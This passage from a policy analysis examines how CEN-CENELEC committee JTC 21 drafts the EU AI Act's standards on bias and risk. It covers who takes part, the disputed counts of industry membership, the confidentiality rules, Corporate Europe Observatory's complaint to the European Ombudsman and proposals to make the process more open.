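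*Test-Achats* shows that sound statistics do not justify a rule that allows unequal treatment, but the 5-point limit is easier to defend than the insurance rule. The limit only determines when the software gets a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and does not permit anyone to use age as a factor. An authority can rebut the presumption, and every applicant can still sue under discrimination law. The Court also tends to give the Commission considerable latitude in technical assessments. It might well uphold the citation and stress that passing the test does not make a difference in treatment lawful.

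The risk standard is more vulnerable to challenge, mainly because of Regulation 1025/2012 rather than the Charter. The Regulation allows the Commission to cite a standard only if it satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover. The risk standard does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a claimant could seek annulment on the ground that it does not satisfy the duty to reach an acceptable residual risk, unless the Commission excluded that duty from the citation.

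A court may be able to change what a standard means without annulling anything. Suppose the bias standard keeps its wording on "unwanted" bias, and a company argues that it wanted its software to favour younger applicants. The Court of Justice could interpret the clause in line with the Charter and rule that no provider can treat prohibited discrimination as wanted.

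## Who takes part in writing the standards and what the public can see

A court can review a clause on bias only after the Commission has cited the standard. The clause is much easier to change while JTC 21 is drafting it, but few people outside the committee can read the text at that stage, and the committee doesn't publish a list of its members.

### Joining the committee

Most experts join through a national standards body. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the process in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation based partly on interviews with insiders. A company pays the national body's membership fee and then asks to join the national delegation. If it has branches in several EU countries, it can do this in each of them.

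An organisation can also apply for liaison status, which lets it send experts without going through a country. COBALT, an EU-funded research project on cybersecurity certification, had this status by February 2026, according to ETUC.

In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. Only the national bodies vote on drafts, though liaison organisations can argue for changes. For example, a trade union with an expert in a working group might persuade the group to add a comparison of age groups to the bias standard. If the group refuses, the union has to persuade national bodies to vote against the draft.

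Membership fees vary by country, but the time required is usually the larger burden. The working group meetings in London and Delft, for example, lasted five days and three days. If the ranking company has ten employees and one spends a day a week on standards, that takes 2% of the company's working time, not counting travel. A company with 10,000 employees could have ten people work on standards full-time using 0.1% of its working time.

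Companies that can afford to take part early may also influence the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on bias can offer it as a starting text, and will have less to change if the final standard stays close to it.

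The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC but not to ETSI, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Participation through national standards bodies only partly addresses that concern, since a US company with an office in Germany can join through the German body.

### The four EU-funded organisations

The EU pays four organisations to represent people and companies that could not otherwise afford to take part. These are called Annex III organisations, after the part of Regulation 1025/2012 that sets the conditions for their funding. The table uses figures from the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. The grant amounts are yearly averages and cover all of each organisation's work on standards, not only AI.

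| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small companies | Leads working group 2, which writes the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all five working groups; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
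| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and produces its newsletter | €366,000 |

The grants total about €4.2 million, of which nearly 40% goes to SBS. Small companies need the help, but SBS represents businesses, including ones like the ranking company. The nurse in 80th place would have to rely for representation on ETUC, which gets the least money, or on Equinet, the network of equality bodies. Equinet also takes part in the drafting, as do the children's rights group 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms.

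The Commission says EU funding covers most of the four organisations' costs, but acknowledges that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies are run and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

### Two counts of the membership

Corporate Europe Observatory counted mostly commercial members in JTC 21, while the committee's own questionnaire found a non-commercial majority.

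| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| People counted | 143 people who said online that they took part | 146 people who replied, out of 195 eligible |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

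Each count left some people out. Corporate Europe Observatory relied heavily on LinkedIn, where consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their work on AI standards. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed over a quarter of them.

Forty-nine of the 195 people who could have answered the questionnaire did not, and ETUC warns that the replies may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents, a bare majority, belonged to the non-commercial groups, the commercial share of the whole committee would be 37% if none of the non-respondents worked for a company or consultancy, and 62% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of 55% is well within that range.

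The balance between commercial and non-commercial participants also depends on how people are categorised. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society, which leaves 29 others out of 143. If those 29 all worked for public authorities or were independent, the non-commercial group would have 65 people. Seven more would give it a majority, and seven of the 24 consultants might well call themselves independent, which a freelancer can truthfully do even if a software vendor pays for their time.

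In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. Some new experts may have joined in the nine weeks before the questionnaire went out, but the difference in methods probably explains more of the change.

Neither count measures influence. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, and several former employees of the big companies were still on it. An anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries before learning that they "all have the same line manager". This matters in a working group that decides by consensus, because one company's proposal can appear to have the support of seven countries. Consultants make it even harder to tell who supports what, because speakers in meetings are identified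 only by name and country.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. The companies don't always get what they want. For example, the Commission refused to accept the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. Outsiders can't tell how often the companies succeed, because they can't compare a company's proposals with the drafts that followed.

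### What outsiders can see

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not be made available" outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. These documents include early drafts, experts' contributions, agendas and minutes. Members can find them on an internal platform, and the Commission suggests that anyone interested can register with a national body to get access. But people who join this way must follow the same rules, so they can't publish the documents.

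The code of conduct also restricts what experts may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a general ban on revealing other participants' identity or affiliation. The wording the Commission gave the Ombudsman is narrower. It applies when someone uses information not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with prior consent. Experts may still interpret the rule broadly. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

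Copyright separately restricts what experts can publish. They assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. Experts may still use their own contributions elsewhere if this doesn't harm sales of the common text. An engineer who proposed the top-ten clause could therefore probably publish her own proposal, but not the working group's version of it.

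The public can see more of JTC 21's work than of most committees' work. People can follow it through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described these efforts to the Ombudsman. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben also published an overview of several dozen projects, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. These sources give the subject and progress of each standard, but not which expert proposed a clause or why the group rejected an alternative.

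Outsiders can first read a full draft at the public enquiry, through a national body. By then the working group has settled most of its disagreements. The Commission can see drafts earlier because CEN and CENELEC have to send them on request. CEN also provides drafts to the other two European standards organisations.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2, which writes the risk standard. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

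This answer depended on what it means to hold a document, because EU rules on access to documents cover what an institution possesses. The Commission had written in January that the minutes were on the committee's platform, and it later told the European Ombudsman that five officials from the unit in charge of the AI Act had access to JTC 21's folders there. Officials can therefore apparently read minutes that the public cannot request. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review the refusal but did not. It had already complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July.

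The complaint relied on the Court of Justice's rulings that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It asked for four changes:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts.
- Consultants should publicly declare their interests and their clients.
- The committee's minutes and working documents should be public.
- The Commission should ensure a better balance of interests.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several sets of documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and the organisations they work for. She considered the case important partly because the drafters would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental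 rights.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it couldn't say how many members came from industry, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that the Court's ruling on public access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It said that disclosing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so it has to refuse access unless there is an overriding public interest.

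The commercial argument is strongest for a nearly finished draft, which some companies would read instead of buying the standard. It is much weaker for an agenda or a list of employers, because neither could replace the standard. In its earlier reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission also cited the protection of personal data. Listing only the organisations and the number of experts from each would largely avoid that problem, since no individuals would have to be named.

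The legal argument also has a gap, which Anjinho pointed out on 30 April. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court ruled on finished standards and took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. There could therefore still be an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Anjinho asked the Commission to meet by mid-June to discuss whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

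The complainant also wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare they have no conflict of interest, and that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. But this requirement applies to experts who sit in a personal capacity. The groups also include companies and trade associations, which openly represent an interest. JTC 21 could adopt the same practice without losing any engineers.

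Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. She stressed that procedures for writing such standards should be transparent, and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards organisations more open. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

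Corporate Europe Observatory got much less than it had asked for. The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, so her finding that the Commission did its job properly does not settle whether the committee is open enough. The Commission can probably apply the most pressure through its next standardisation request. The current one already requires reports on who is represented, and a future one could require CEN and CENELEC to publish them. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would go further by requiring a public list of stakeholders for each standard.

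### Should engineers and companies decide questions of rights?

Critics of the process argue that the wrong people sit on the committee, and that no private committee should decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Adding union and consumer experts would help with the first objection but not the second, because even a balanced committee would have no mandate from voters.

In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), its researcher Bram Vranken calls the decision to delegate public policy on AI to a private body "deeply problematic". Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long taken part in European standardisation, asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical terms. Shrishak raises the more practical concern that even if a standard lists the steps for finding and treating bias, a company can complete them all and still sell software that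 harms people.

*Standardised bias?*, by the legal scholars Peter Davis and Rebecca Schmidt, describes a dilemma for the committee. It can decide contested questions about bias itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or it can seek consensus among groups with opposing interests, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. The resulting standard could be too vague to help providers or too rigid for the many uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt add that criticising lawmakers for leaving these questions to standards bodies is easier than finding an alternative within the AI Act's framework.

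The Commission defends the industry majority by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. In its 2025 response, it called this majority a "functional feature" of technical standards. It also pointed out that more experts in law and fundamental rights take part in JTC 21 than in the committees for other safety laws.

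This is convincing for much of the work. A committee of human rights lawyers might require a test on 5,000 suitable applicants from every ethnic group without realising that few vendors could find that many. Engineers also know how a vendor could manipulate a test, for example by choosing a favourable cut-off. But knowing how to measure a gap between older and younger applicants does not give engineers special insight into how large a gap older people should have to accept, and companies have a financial interest in a loose limit.

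The Commission's reply is mostly about the committee's membership. It answers the objection to private rule-making mainly by saying that it reviews every standard before citing it and that governments and Parliament can object afterwards. That answer is reasonable if the Commission examines the value judgements in a standard as closely as the technical content. Outsiders could believe this more easily if they could read the reasons for those judgements.

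### Proposals for a more open process

Requiring experts to declare their interests would be the easiest reform to introduce. Each expert would name their employer, and each consultant would name the clients paying for the work, so other members would know when several speakers represent the same company. This would cost almost nothing and exclude nobody. It would not change who can afford to attend, however, and a company could still recruit sympathetic experts without paying them directly.

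Outsiders would learn more from published minutes, but an engineer may be less willing to admit that her employer's product fails a proposed test if a competitor or journalist can read about it. Frank discussion might then move to private calls. The committee could instead publish its decisions on comments, with reasons but without individuals' names. An equality body could then learn, for example, that the group had considered comparing age groups and why it rejected the idea. This would help anyone who later has to interpret or challenge the clause.

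Adding experts in fundamental rights to the drafting groups would affect the text most directly. According to Davis and Schmidt, the Commission's draft request of January 2025 instructed CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection. The small group that CEN and CENELEC asked for in October 2025 to finish the late drafts was a missed opportunity to add them, because it was open only to what CEN-CENELEC called "already-active experts".

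A few such experts could have more influence than their numbers suggest. Consensus doesn't require everyone to agree, but the group must deal with sustained opposition from any important interest. One discrimination lawyer can't block a clause alone, but she could delay it if equality bodies or trade unions backed her objection. She also has to be in the meeting, and a non-profit with two experts can't cover five working groups that meet for days at a time. Paying for more of these experts' time would probably change the standards more than a quota that civil society organisations could not fill. The Ada Lovelace Institute has also examined institutional changes beyond participation that might give the public more control over how the Act's requirements take shape.
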